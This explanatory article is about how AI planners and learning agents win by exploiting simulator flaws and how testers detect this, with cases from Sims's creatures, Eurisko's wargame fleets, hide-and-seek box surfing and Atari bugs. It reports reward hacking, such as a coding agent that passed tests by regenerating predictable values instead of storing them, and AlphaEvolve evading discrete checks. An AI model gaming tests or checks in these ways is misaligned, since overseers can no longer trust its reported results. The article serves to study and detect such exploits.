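# Detecting when an AI planner's winning strategy exploits simulator flaws

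## What it means for a plan to exploit a simulator flaw

An AI planner is a computer system that searches for the actions that earn the highest score. It usually searches in a simulator, because trials in the real world are slow and expensive, and a bad one can break a machine or hurt someone. A simulator is any model that computes the outcome of a plan, such as a physics engine, a set of wargame rules, a neural network that predicts the next moment, or a language model acting as umpire. Every simulator has errors, and a search that tries enough plans will find some that score well only because of an error and fail in the real world. The score alone doesn't distinguish these plans from good ones. Researchers have found such plans in robotics, games and engineering design since at least 1994.

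A plan is the set of actions that the search produces. It can be a fixed sequence, such as "turn left, drive ten metres, stop", or a policy, which is a rule, usually a neural network, that picks the next action from what the system observes. In reinforcement learning, a policy acts in the simulator, the simulator returns a numerical reward after each step, and a learning algorithm adjusts the network so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. An evolutionary planner starts with a population of candidates, scores them all, keeps the best, and makes altered copies of those for the next round. In both cases, only the reward or score guides the search. Interconnects' *Setting ourselves up for exploitation* describes reinforcement learning as a general optimizer with access only to the world it is placed in and the tools it has there. If that world is a flawed simulator, the planner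 can use the flaws like any other part of it.

### The definition

Let J_sim(p) be the average score of plan p in the simulator, and J_real(p) its average score when people carry it out in the world. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) defines both as expected returns. An expected return is the total reward a policy collects over a run, with later rewards counting for somewhat less, averaged over the chance events of the run. The difference J_sim(p) − J_real(p) is the plan's reality gap. Aljalbout and colleagues instead use "reality gap" for the mismatch between the two environments, and call the absolute size of the difference the "performance gap". *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) keeps the sign of the difference, which is useful because the dangerous plans are the ones that score higher in the simulator than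 in the world.

Nearly every plan has a reality gap, so a gap alone does not make a plan an exploit. Suppose a simulator sets the drag of water slightly too low, so that every swimming robot looks 10 percent faster than it is. A standard design scores 1.1 metres per second in the simulator and swims at 1.0 in a tank. A new design scores 1.65 and swims at 1.5. The new design's score is inflated by more than the standard design's, but it is still the better robot. A third design that scores 4.0 and barely moves in the tank is an exploit, because its whole lead comes from the simulator.

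The comparison therefore has to be with the best ordinary plan, b: the best one that competent people or established methods would have put forward anyway. Plan p is a simulator exploit when

J_sim(p) > J_sim(b), but J_real(p) ≤ J_real(b),

and an error in the simulator accounts for the reversal, so that correcting the error removes p's lead.

The definition includes the clause about correction for two reasons. First, a plan can fail in the world through bad luck or careless execution, even when the simulator is not at fault. Second, in many settings, such as wargaming, nobody will ever carry out the plans in the world to measure J_real. The only test left is to correct the suspected error and score both plans again, which requires someone to suspect the error. A plan that owes only part of its lead to an error, and keeps the rest after the correction, is not an exploit under this definition,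 though the error still inflated its original score.

### Karl Sims's swimmers

The best-known case comes from Karl Sims, a computer graphics researcher who bred virtual creatures made of jointed blocks. In his *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (1994), the computer creates several hundred creatures, tests each on a task such as swimming, keeps the most successful, then copies, combines and randomly mutates their genes to make a new population. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of researchers' first-hand accounts, reports that some creatures swam at unrealistic speeds by rapidly twitching small body parts. Their energy came from the method the simulator first used to calculate motion over time.

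A physics simulator cannot follow motion continuously. It advances in small time steps of length Δt, and the simplest way to do that, the explicit Euler method, treats velocity and force as constant through each step. Take a weight on a spring, the textbook stand-in for anything that swings back and forth. Call its position x, its velocity v and its frequency ω (in radians per second, so a larger ω means a faster swing). One Euler step gives

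new x = x + v·Δt

new v = v − ω²·x·Δt

For a weight of unit mass the energy is E = ½(v² + ω²x²), and without friction it should never change. Put the new values into that expression. The velocity term contributes −2ω²xv·Δt and the position term +2ω²xv·Δt, which cancel, and what remains is

new E = E · (1 + (ωΔt)²)

Every step multiplies the spring's energy by a number larger than 1. When ωΔt = 0.1, the factor is 1.01, so after 100 steps the spring has about 2.7 times the energy it started with, even though nothing in the simulated world supplied the extra energy.

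The gain depends on the square of ω, which explains the twitching. With a time step of a hundredth of a second, a limb swinging at ω = 1 gains about 1 percent in a simulated second. At ω = 10 it gains 170 percent, and at ω = 30 it ends the second with about 5,500 times its initial energy. These figures only illustrate the mechanism, because Sims's creatures were not frictionless springs and the simulated water drained energy from them. Still, a mutation that made a limb twitch a little faster gave the creature a little extra energy, so it moved faster and had more offspring, which inherited the faster twitch.

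A tester can check for this flaw by shortening the time step. With a step one tenth as long, the limb at ω = 10 gains only about 10 percent in the same second, instead of 170 percent. A real swimmer's speed doesn't depend on a simulator's time step, so a result that changes with it is suspect. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, recommends replaying a sample of successful runs with a smaller step, tighter solver tolerances or altered contact settings, and discarding behaviours that no longer succeed. Sims switched to a more accurate integration method. He also had to repair the collision code, because some creatures bred for jumping knocked the corners of two of their own body parts together, which set off an error that threw them into the air. After the repairs, evolution produced many other ways of moving that broke no physical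 law.

The error in the swimmers' simulator affected every creature, but in a later project on soft robots by Cheney and colleagues, the simulator's accuracy depended on the robot. To save computing time, it used longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells. Lehman and colleagues recount that the robots evolved bodies with only a few cells. With the long time step, the lowest cells sank into the ground between steps, before the collision code registered any contact, and the physics engine then pushed them out again. These pushes made the robots vibrate across the floor. The team increased the damping at ground contact, set a minimum body size and changed the rule for the time step. Anyone who had checked the simulator only on larger bodies would have found little wrong with it, because it was least accurate for the small bodies that the search had moved to.

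In 1997 Robert Feldt used evolution to design control software for the gear that stops aircraft on a carrier deck. The aircraft hooks a cable that runs to two drums, and the software sets the pressure on the drums. The score rewarded low stress on the aircraft, hook, cable and pilot. Feldt expected the problem to take many generations, yet nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. They created a force so large that the number didn't fit in the computer's memory and rolled over to zero, which the program scored as a perfectly gentle stop. The flaw was exposed because success came too easily. Feldt could find no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so suspicion fell on the simulator.

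### Close relatives of an exploit

Sims's early land creatures also got high scores in an unintended way, but more accurate physics would not have prevented it. The score was average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds, and evolution produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over, some with a somersault. The simulator modeled this correctly, since a real tower of the same shape would fall just as fast. The fault was in the goal, which rewarded speed when Sims wanted locomotion. He fixed this by letting each creature settle to the ground before the measurement began.

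Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, name the two sides of this distinction for software. The requirement gap lies between what people want and what they wrote down, and the model gap lies between the test environment and the world. Their example is a key-value store, a program that saves values under names and returns them on request. An AI agent asked to speed one up achieved a sixfold gain and passed every correctness test. It had stopped storing the values and was regenerating them on the fly, because the benchmark's values were predictable. Nobody had written down that the store must keep the values it is given (requirement gap), and real users send arbitrary values (model gap). Krentsel and colleagues call exploiting either gap "reward hacking". A simulator exploit is reward hacking that uses the model gap, though one plan can use both gaps, as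 in their example. The distinction still matters in practice because each gap needs its own repair, in this case an explicit storage requirement and a more realistic workload.

Whether beating a weak opponent counts as exploiting a simulator flaw depends on the purpose of the simulation, so it cannot be determined from the moves alone. In a 1997 class at the University of Texas at Austin, students entered programs in a five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe tournament on an infinitely large board. One evolved neural network won many games by opening with a move extremely far away. Its opponents expanded their internal boards to include that square, ran out of memory and crashed. These wins were real because the task was to beat those particular programs. If the programs had been stand-ins for competent human players, the same opening would have been a simulator exploit, because it would give no advantage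 against those players.

An odd plan is worth testing, but its oddness is a poor reason to reject it, because some odd plans are good. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved controllers on physical robots with two wheels and two light sensors, expecting them to steer smoothly toward a lamp. Many of the robots spun toward it instead, and others drove backward. The spinning robots coped better with differences between individual machines, worked at higher motor speeds and were less likely to get stuck in corners. In another account in the same collection, Babak Hodjat's system solved a signal-routing problem with fewer rules than the experimenters thought a correct solution needed. They ran the solution on every possible input, expecting to find a bug, but it was correct every time.

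### Why a stronger search makes it worse

Suppose a planner tries 1,000 plans, each of which would score exactly 50 in the real world. The simulator adds a random error to each score, drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5. The planner keeps the plan with the highest simulated score, which is the one with the largest error because the plans are equally good. The largest of 1,000 such errors is on average about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner appears to score 50 + 3.24 × 5, or about 66, but it scores 50 when somebody carries it out. The winner would appear to score about 58 with 10 plans and about 74 with a million, so a larger search raises the winner's simulated score without improving the real result.

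Plans usually differ in true value as well, so picking the highest scorer tends to find a better plan than average. If the true values also vary around 50 with a standard deviation of 5, the winner among 1,000 scores about 73 and is worth about 61. Its score overstates the improvement over the average by a factor of two, because half of the variance in the scores is error.

Small random errors are less serious than a rare bug with a huge effect, like Feldt's overflow. If one plan in 1,000 triggers a bug that lifts it above every sound plan, a search through 10 plans has a 1 percent chance of including such a plan. A search through 1,000 has a 63 percent chance, and a search through 10,000 will miss less than once in 20,000 tries. These figures understate the problem because they assume plans are drawn at random, while planners build on whatever scored well before. When an error raises the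 score slightly for a little twitching, as it did for Sims's swimmers, each round of selection favors plans that exploit the error more.

The problem persists with modern methods. In AlphaEvolve, a language model rewrites programs and an automatic evaluator scores the results. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports applying it to 67 mathematical problems and improving on the best known solutions in several cases. The paper also describes a "cheating phenomenon". Some conditions, such as that a function be positive everywhere, are hard to check in full, so the evaluator checked a discrete version of them. A function could then pass even if it dipped below zero between the checked points, and the same search that found better constructions also found loopholes of this sort.

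### The simulation optimization bias

Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, put a formula to this for robots. They write ξ for the physical parameters of the simulator, such as masses, friction coefficients and delays. Nobody knows the true values, so they treat ξ as a random draw from a range of possibilities. The symbol θ stands for the adjustable numbers inside the policy, and J(θ, ξ) for the expected return of that policy under those parameters. The best that any policy can achieve across the whole range is max_θ E[J(θ, ξ)], where E means the average over ξ. No computer can average over infinitely many simulators, so the planner draws n of them and looks for the policy with the highest average on those:

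Ĵ_n(θ) = (1/n) · [J(θ, ξ₁) + … + J(θ, ξ_n)]

(Training over many versions of a simulator in this way is domain randomization.) The simulation optimization bias is the difference between what the planner reports, on average, and what is achievable:

b = E[max_θ Ĵ_n(θ)] − max_θ E[J(θ, ξ)] ≥ 0

We can prove that b cannot be negative by comparing the policy that does best on the n sampled simulators with any policy θ′ fixed in advance. The best policy on those simulators scores at least as well on them as θ′ does, so max_θ Ĵ_n(θ) ≥ Ĵ_n(θ′). When we average both sides over all possible draws, the left side becomes the first term of b. The right side becomes the true value of θ′, because θ′ was fixed in advance and its sampling errors average to zero. The inequality holds for every θ′, including the truly best policy, so the first term of b is at least as large as the second. This is a case of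 Jensen's inequality, which applies because taking a maximum is a convex function, and the average of a convex function is never less than the function of the average.

Suppose policy A scores 60 in one simulator and 40 in another, and policy B does the reverse. If each simulator is equally likely, both policies are worth 50. A planner that draws a single simulator will always find a policy that scores 60, so its estimate is biased upward by 10. If it draws two, half the time both draws are the same simulator and the best policy scores 60. The other half of the time the draws differ and both policies average 50. The expected estimate is therefore 55, and the bias falls to 5.

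Muratore and colleagues prove that the bias b never grows, on average, as the number of simulators n increases. This follows because an average over n + 1 simulators equals the average of n + 1 smaller averages, each leaving out one simulator, and the maximum of an average cannot exceed the average of the maxima. The bias cannot be computed because it depends on the unknown true optimum, so they estimate a candidate policy's optimality gap, which is how much better the best policy would do. On average, the estimate from sampled simulators is too large by exactly b. The true gap is never negative, so if the expected estimate is small, b must be small too. Their algorithm uses the estimate to decide when to stop training.

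The bias also arises outside robotics. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives it in the same way for decisions that people optimize against a finite set of data, and attributes the name "optimizer's curse" to Smith and Winkler (2006).

The argument assumes that the real world is another draw from the same distribution as the simulators. If every sampled simulator uses the same Euler method or lacks the same wall, they all share the error, and averaging over them doesn't remove it. A plan can then score very well across a thousand randomized simulators and still be an exploit.

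### Five kinds of flaw

Whether a test can expose an exploit depends a good deal on what is wrong with the simulator. In a numerical error, the equations are right but the computer solves them inaccurately. Examples are Sims's integration method, Feldt's overflow and the soft robots' long time steps. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that designers knowingly accept some numerical error because smaller steps and better methods take more computing time.

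A wrong parameter is a wrong number in a correct equation, such as friction set too low, an inaccurate mass, or a delay set to zero. The true values are hard to measure, and some drift as a machine wears. A policy tuned to the wrong number may overshoot or fall short on the real robot.

A simulator that lacks a constraint permits things that are impossible in the real world. William Punch worked with physicists who wanted low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the search placed all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists patched their energy model, the next run broke a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration. *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2* (2026) lists a similar problem in robotics as one way of overfitting to a simulator, where policies take shortcuts through space that no robot could enter. *Physical AI* distinguishes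 a simulator with wrong parameters from one that lacks a mechanism altogether. This matters for testing because a tester can vary a parameter such as a friction coefficient, but has nothing to vary if the model lacks a rule that keeps two bodies apart.

Some plans exploit unrealistic information, which the simulator provides but nobody could have in the real world. Liu and colleagues note that a simulator may give the policy the complete state of the world, whereas real sensors give partial, noisy and delayed readings. A simulator can also provide such information by accident. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune wanted to evolve networks that learn which objects are edible, but they presented food and poison in strict alternation. High-scoring networks evolved that ignored nearly all sensory input and ate an item only if the previous one had been poison. Shuffling the order of the items eliminated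 this strategy.

The fifth kind is a wrong model of the opponent, or of anyone else whose behaviour affects the outcome. Aljalbout and colleagues describe simulated humans as mostly simple agents with preset movements and basic reactions, and a policy can exploit their behaviour. In a wargame the opponent's choices largely decide the result, so an enemy who never adapts can make a poor plan look excellent.

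### Four ways to catch an exploit

A test for exploits has to use something that the search has not already used. *Physical AI* points out, for example, that robot trials used to select a policy cannot also certify it. Any test can miss an exploit by passing it, or raise a false alarm by rejecting a sound plan.

One method is to rerun the plan under changed physics, with different friction, masses or delays. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) cautions that stability under such changes does not establish a match with reality. Another method is to score the plan in a second simulator, written separately or learned from data, which may not share the first one's errors. Experts in the domain can also review the plan. In one case, a specialist looked at high-scoring maps of underground rock from an evolutionary search and said that nobody with the slightest experience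 of seismic data could take them for a solution. The remaining method is to run a search for scenarios in which the plan fails.

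## Eurisko's fleets and the search for broken wargame rules

A wargame's rulebook is a simulator that players run by hand, following rules that set what each weapon costs and what happens when it hits. Anyone can read the rules, but a long rulebook allows so many combinations that nobody checks them all, so errors can go unnoticed. In 1981 Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, had his program Eurisko search the rulebook of a game he had never played. The resulting fleet won the game's American championship.

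Lenat's 1983 papers *EURISKO* and *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* describe how Eurisko designed fleets for the wargame Traveller: Trillion Credit Squadron. Each player spent an imaginary trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships, then fought the other players' fleets in a knockout tournament. A fleet could contain up to 100 ships, and the designer had to choose about 50 features for each one, such as armour, agility, fuel and weapons. Nearly every choice involved a trade-off. Thicker armour, for example, cost money and made the ship heavier and less agile.

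### How the search worked

Lenat entered 146 concepts by hand, covering the weapons, the types of damage and the course of a battle. He also supplied a starting fleet of twenty large ships, each with one huge gun. Most human entrants brought similar fleets. The game's designers had built a linear programming model, a standard tool for finding the best mix under a set of constraints, and its solution was also about twenty huge ships.

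Eurisko altered the fleet, discarded illegal designs, and simulated a battle between the new version and the old. It then compared the winner with the loser and turned the differences into rules of thumb to guide the next alterations. Over many battles, the fleets moved toward more ships, smaller ships and heavier armour. One very general rule of thumb was that the best choice in this game is usually near the extreme but not quite at it. By the time Lenat wrote up the work in 1982, the search had used 1,300 hours of computer time.

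Lenat read the results every morning, deleted rules of thumb he thought were wrong and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself about 60 percent of the credit for the win and Eurisko 40 percent, and said that neither could have won alone, though the loopholes all came from the program. An essay on LessWrong, *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win*, argues that even 40 percent is probably too generous to Eurisko, which may have been little more than a tool for tedious simulations. Either way, an expert inspected the designs daily, understood most of the loopholes and kept them because he wanted to win the tournament.

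### The 1981 fleet

The winning fleet had 96 ships. Seventy-five of them were of one type, slow and heavily armoured, with many small missile weapons and no big gun. Lenat gives the course of a typical battle against twenty conventional ships:

| After exchange of fire | Eurisko's ships | Enemy ships |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 96 | 20 |
| 1 | 81 | 15 |
| 2 | 70 | 11 |
| 4 | 46 | 1 |

The enemy's guns could destroy any ship with a single shot, and most of them hit something in the first exchange. But each gun sank only one ship at a time, so its extra power was wasted on a small, cheap target. Twenty guns that sink fifteen ships per exchange would need more than six exchanges to sink 96, even with no losses, and Eurisko's fleet finished the battle in five.

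In one simulated battle, the losing side's only survivor happened to be a lifeboat that the other fleet could not hit. Eurisko turned this into a design rule, so the tournament fleet included one tiny, unarmed and extremely agile ship. If the battle went badly, this ship could hold the front line alone while the rest withdrew, repaired themselves and came back to start the battle again. In the final, Lenat explained this to his opponent, who did some calculations and surrendered without fighting. An earlier opponent had also resigned before firing a shot.

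Experienced players had jeered at the fleet because it had almost no large weapons. They saw at once that it was odd, but mistook the oddness for weakness. Opponents learned that the fleet was strong when they did the arithmetic at the table or lost their ships, and the organisers learned it from the results.

### New rules and new loopholes

The organisers responded by banning the repair of damaged ships in the 1982 rules, which made the unhittable ship nearly useless. They also closed two loopholes that Lenat describes in the companion paper. Small fighters normally needed a carrier to reach the battle, but Eurisko's fighters carried just enough equipment to get there alone and then discarded it. The rules also required every fleet to hold some ships back as fuel tankers. Lenat's side used warships for this, and whenever a ship at the front took moderate damage, it swapped places with a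 fresh one from the rear. The old rules explicitly allowed this swap, but under the new rules it was no longer instantaneous.

According to Lenat, the changes created more loopholes than they removed. Under the new rules, for instance, a fleet could benefit if a damaged ship fired on itself and sank, because the ship would otherwise reduce the whole fleet's agility.

George Johnson, a journalist who interviewed Lenat, reports in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (1984) that the organisers released the final 1982 rules only a week or so before the tournament. That would not have been enough time for the first year's search, but some of Eurisko's general rules of thumb still applied. Its preference for near-extremes quickly led to a ship with practically no defence, which filled a key role in the new fleet. That fleet also won. Lenat told Johnson that the organisers then threatened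 to end the tournaments if he entered and won again, so he stopped. He was still looking forward to the next contest when he revised his own paper in October 1982.

Some later retellings say that Eurisko won in 1982 with much the same strategy, by sinking its own damaged ships. Others describe the 1981 ships as immobile boats with no defence. Lenat's account differs on both points. He describes the main ship of 1981 as slow and heavily armoured, and most of the 1982 fleet as very fast and unarmoured.

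### A fair win, but poor advice for a navy

The tournament judged fleets only by its own rules, so Eurisko's win was legitimate and there was no gap between simulation and reality. The same fleet would be a simulator exploit if somebody offered it as a good way to build real warships. Lenat says that Eurisko had found "unrealistic loopholes" and that little of what it found might apply to real naval design.

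His clearest example is a rule about casualties. A hit on the crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 fell to 100 and a crew of 82 fell to 10. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100 on board, enough to run the ship at full strength. If the rule had removed half the crew instead, the two extra people would have made almost no difference.

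Other tricks depended on something the rules left out. Moving a damaged ship to the rear and bringing up a replacement takes time, but under the 1981 rules it took none. The organisers also restored the winner's fleet completely after every battle, so a fleet that won after losing 50 of its 96 ships began the next battle at full strength. A navy would have to start that battle with the remaining 46, so part of Eurisko's advantage came from the tournament not carrying losses over between battles.

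The rule changes resembled the correction test for an exploit, and they made many of Eurisko's best designs illegal or useless. Those designs therefore depended on particular rules, but the new rules weren't necessarily more accurate, because the organisers were trying to save their game and had no real fleet to compare the rules with.

Eurisko did produce an exploit in the ordinary sense when Lenat applied it to computer chip design. While generalizing a piece of its own code, it dropped the conditions that kept a search inside the edges of a rectangular grid. Lenat reports that the grid then wrapped around, making positions on the right edge neighbours of positions on the left, and that Eurisko found a remarkably small memory cell. People discovered the bug when they examined the design. The memory cell would work as drawn only on a Möbius strip, which is a strip with a half-twist and its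 ends joined.

### Gamebreaker and the measurement of balance

Almost forty years later, the US military paid people to look for this kind of advantage. In February 2020, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) published a call for proposals, *Gamebreaker*. It asked for AI methods that measure the balance of a strategy game, find what the balance depends on, and predict which new weapons or rules would upset it. DARPA's *Gamebreaker AI Effort Gets Under Way* (2020) lists the nine teams the agency chose. Each team had to develop its method on one game and test it on another to show that it generalized. The games included StarCraft II, a football simulator and Command: Modern Operations, a detailed simulation of modern warfare. Lockheed Martin's team included Cycorp, which Lenat had founded.

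DARPA defined a game as balanced if players of equal skill each win about half the time, and as unbalanced if the game's conditions make one side win much more often.

By this measure, Trillion Credit Squadron was perfectly balanced. Both players had the same budget and rules, so two equally skilled players would each win half their games, no matter how many loopholes the rules contained. DARPA recognised that symmetrical games are easy to call balanced, and also asked teams to measure how much a particular weapon or strategy raises a side's win rate. That second measure could have exposed Eurisko's fleet, but only if one of the computer players had tried something like it instead of the usual fleet of twenty giant ships.

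Measuring win rates by playing games is slow. Over n games between equal players, the observed win rate has a standard error of 0.5/√n, so it takes about 2,500 games to tell a true rate of 52 percent from 50 percent with reasonable confidence. A tester would have to repeat this for every combination of rules.

A team at Purdue University reduced the work by training a neural network to predict the outcome of a match from its starting conditions. DeLaurentis (2020) calls the method Learning to Gamebreak. It uses microRTS, a small open-source strategy game. Mall, Dachowicz and colleagues (2021) describe matches between identical computer players who start from unequal positions, so the inequality, not a difference in skill, explains who wins. SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) then calculates how much each starting condition contributed to each prediction.

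Suppose extra workers raise one side's predicted win rate from 50 to 60 percent, a cheaper barracks raises it from 50 to 55, and both together raise it to 80. Workers add 10 points if the tester introduces them before the cheaper barracks and 25 if afterwards, so their SHAP value is the average, 17.5. The barracks adds 5 or 20 points, so its value is 12.5. The two values add up to the full 30-point gain. A tester who tried each change only on its own would have expected a total of 15 points, half the actual gain. This matters for finding loopholes because, as Lenat observed, many of Eurisko's advantages came from combining rules that were harmless separately.

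DeLaurentis, Panchal and colleagues (2021) report in *Toward automated game balance* that the method efficiently identified the settings that unbalanced microRTS, a small research game, and could adjust them to restore balance. A Purdue master's thesis, *Feasibility of Game Theory and Mechanism Design Techniques to Understand Game Balance*, found that game theory could also detect imbalances in microRTS and suggested using it to create imbalances.

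Little else seems to be public. Defense Daily (2020) reported that each team had a $1 million contract and that DARPA planned the final demonstrations for August and September 2021. DARPA's web page for the programme lists it as complete but gives no results. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) mentions follow-up work with industry. There seems to be no public account of a broken rule in Command, the game where one would have been most interesting.

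### Does a broken rule teach anything about war?

The programme's manager, Dan Javorsek, hoped to carry the methods over from commercial games to the military's own wargames. Northrop Grumman worked with the game Command. Joshua Bernstein, the company's director of advanced intelligent systems, told Breaking Defense in *DARPA Wants Wargame AI To Never Fight Fair* that because the game bases its units on real systems, breaking it could expose the assumptions behind a weapon's design. In ASDNews' *NOC Awarded DARPA Gamebreaker Contract*, the head of the game's publisher wondered whether the AI would find loopholes that needed attention or strategies that would work in the real world.

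John Breeden, a technology columnist, doubted that the results would apply even from one game to another. In Nextgov's *For the Military, Destroying the Earth in Games May Help to Save…*, he argues that any exploitable flaw is specific to one game, and that the game's developers soon fix it or players learn to counter it. His example is the "Zerg rush" in StarCraft II, an early attack with masses of cheap troops. It won many games at first, but a player who expects it can now defeat it easily.

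The Zerg rush is a poor example of a flaw in the rules, since players learned to beat it by playing differently. It exploited unprepared opponents, and real armies are sometimes unprepared too. It would mislead a planner only if the simulated enemy never learned to prepare for it.

Lenat notes that a program experimenting in a simulator built on Newton's physics might rediscover Newton's laws, but never Einstein's. A search can still uncover consequences of the rules that nobody had worked out, and some of those may hold in the real world. However, it shows only that a plan wins if the rules are right. To learn something about war, somebody has to trace the win back to the rules it depends on and check those rules against evidence from outside the game.

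A single plan can rely on both an obvious flaw in the rules and a limit that may be realistic. In Eurisko's fleet, the crew of 101 worked because of a rounding rule that resembles nothing in a real battle. The swarm of cheap ships worked largely because a huge gun could sink only one at a time, and an analyst could investigate whether a real weapon has that limit. Command makes some of these checks easier, because users can replace its public figures for missile speeds and sensor ranges with more accurate ones and rerun the battle. That won't help if the game leaves out something that would have stopped the plan.

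Finding a broken rule helps the people who maintain a wargame, even if it teaches them nothing about war. The Traveller organisers had to wait for a tournament to learn what their new rules allowed. Raj, McKendrick and colleagues (2026) evolve competing strategies against each other to find and reduce unfairness in wargames. They run the game itself, whereas Purdue used a network's predictions.

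## Game agents that broke the physics engine, and bots built to find such flaws

Eurisko searched rules that anyone could read. A video game's rules of motion are built into its physics engine, the software that calculates how objects move and collide, and most people know them only from watching the screen. Agents trained by reinforcement learning have found ways of moving that an engine allowed but its users had never imagined. Game studios now train agents to find such movements to test their games.

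### Hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider et al., 2019) describes a game of hide-and-seek that OpenAI built in MuJoCo, a physics engine common in robotics research. One to three hiders face one to three seekers in an arena with randomly placed walls, three to nine movable boxes and two ramps. Agents can move, grab objects, and lock objects so that the other team can't move them. A game lasts 240 time steps, and the seekers cannot move for the first 96. After that, the hiders get +1 for each step in which all of them are out of sight and −1 for each step in which a seeker sees any of them, while the seekers get the opposite. Neither team is rewarded directly for using the boxes or ramps.

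The two teams learned by playing against each other. Baker and colleagues give the timing of most stages, and Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* puts the last one at 458 million games.

| Games played (approx.) | New behaviour |
|---|---|
| Start | Hiders run away and seekers chase them |
| 25 million | Hiders build forts from boxes and lock them |
| 100 million | Seekers climb into the forts with ramps |
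| 110 million | Hiders drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them |
| 380 million | Seekers ride on boxes |
| 458 million | Hiders lock every box before building a fort |

The boxes were too high to climb without help, so a seeker dragged one next to a locked ramp, walked up the ramp, stepped onto the box and "surfed" it to the fort. This worked because the simulator let an agent move by applying a force to itself, even when it wasn't touching the ground. A seeker that held on to the box beneath it and pushed itself forward took the box along. A person couldn't move a real crate this way, because whatever pushed the person forward would push the crate backward.

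Box surfing would disappear if agents could push themselves only while standing on the floor, but climbing a ramp would still work. Like Eurisko's fleet, surfing was fair in the game but would be an exploit in a plan for real robots. Quanta Magazine presented it as an innovative use of tools, while Baker and colleagues also list it among the ways their agents exploited small inaccuracies in the environment.

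Baker and colleagues had expected the locked ramps to be the final stage. The reward was little help in noticing the surfing that came next, because each side's reward depends on how well the other side plays. The hiders' reward kept falling even after they learned to lock the boxes. The team also tracked how far objects moved and how many the agents locked. Surfing slightly increased the box movement they measured, but someone had to watch the games to identify the cause.

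The agents behaved in other surprising ways besides surfing. According to OpenAI's list, relayed by the technical publisher Packt, hiders abused the contact physics to remove ramps from the play area, and seekers launched themselves upward by running at a wall with a ramp at just the right angle. In rare cases, hiders took a box and ran away with it endlessly. The researchers stopped the running with a penalty of −10 for any agent that went too far outside an 18-metre square. In a simpler version of the arena, they also penalised agents for taking objects outside. These penalties changed the reward but not the physics. The researchers also kept the movement rule unchanged, so surfing remained possible until the hiders learned to lock the boxes.

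A tester who inspected the agents after 110 million games would have found nothing wrong, although the flaw was there from the start. Randomizing the arenas did not prevent the exploit, because every arena had the same movement rule. Training in the variants without walls never got as far as surfing, so the exploit appeared only in the more varied arenas.

### A million points in Q*bert

Unlike the hide-and-seek researchers, who could later explain the rule their agents used, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) found a flaw that they could not explain. For *Back to Basics*, they trained neural networks on eight Atari games with a basic evolution strategy from the 1970s. In each round, the program made 798 randomly altered copies of a network, let each copy play once, and combined the 50 best into the next network.

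Q*bert is a game from the early 1980s in which the player hops across a pyramid of cubes. One network trained to play it completed the first level and then hopped around seemingly at random. The game did not advance to the second level, the platforms started to blink, and the score climbed to nearly a million before time ran out. Two other training runs with the same settings produced networks that averaged about 16,700 and 5,100 points.

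The winning network triggered the bug in only 8 of 30 test games, which differed in their starting conditions. A tester who ran it once would have had a 73 percent chance of missing the bug, and one who ran it ten times would still have missed it about 4 or 5 percent of the time. The summary statistics were suspicious, though, with an average score of 263,242 points and a standard deviation of 433,050. Because scores can't go below zero, a spread that much larger than the average means that a few scores were far higher than the rest.

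Another Q*bert network used a strategy that looked just as odd but involved no bug and was allowed by the rules. It repeatedly lured an enemy into following it off the edge, which lost it a life but earned enough points to win a new one. A reviewer has to know how the game is supposed to work to tell the two cases apart. Nobody had found the cause of the blinking platforms, so nobody could correct the error and rescore the network that triggered them.

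### Paying bots to go somewhere new

An agent that plays to win is a limited tester because it will often stop looking once it has a method that works. SEED, a research group at the game company Electronic Arts (EA), has worked on this problem since at least 2020. That year, Bergdahl, Gordillo and colleagues used learning bots to find exploits and common problems in shooter games (*Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*).

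Gordillo, Bergdahl and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Playtesting Coverage via Curiosity Driven Reinforcement Learning Agents*, dropped winning from the reward altogether. Their bots explored a map 500 metres square, with cliffs to climb, elevators and sequences of difficult jumps. The program keeps a list of places that any bot has visited. A position more than 5 metres from everything on the list becomes a new entry, and any other position counts as another visit to the nearest entry. The reward for reaching a place that the bots have visited N times is

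R = 0.5 · (1 − N/500)

The first visit to a place earns a reward of almost 0.5, the 250th earns 0.25 and the 500th earns nothing, so the bots have to move to less-visited places to keep earning rewards. Each run lasts a minute of game time, and new runs tend to start from places with few visits.

Gordillo and colleagues used the same list to measure coverage. They estimated that a complete list for the map would have about 25,000 entries, and 320 bots training together reached 90 percent of that total in around 24 hours. Bots that acted at random reached only the easy areas.

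The team had planted some bugs in the map, including a wall segment without a collision box, which the bots walked through. The bots also found several unplanted bugs, though the paper gives no total. At one corner, the slope of the walls let them climb a platform that was supposed to require the elevator. A character could also get stuck in a gap between two platforms. In another gap, between two objects, the physics engine eventually threw the trapped bot into the sky, much as faulty collision code had thrown Sims's jumping creatures.

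Coverage of this kind counts only positions. A map can be 90 percent covered even if no bot has carried a particular object to a particular place, which is what box surfing required. Counting more properties does not easily solve this. When Baker and colleagues rewarded novelty in hide-and-seek, their agents moved the boxes a lot if only new box positions counted. They moved them much less if rotation and speed also counted, because almost anything they did was then new.

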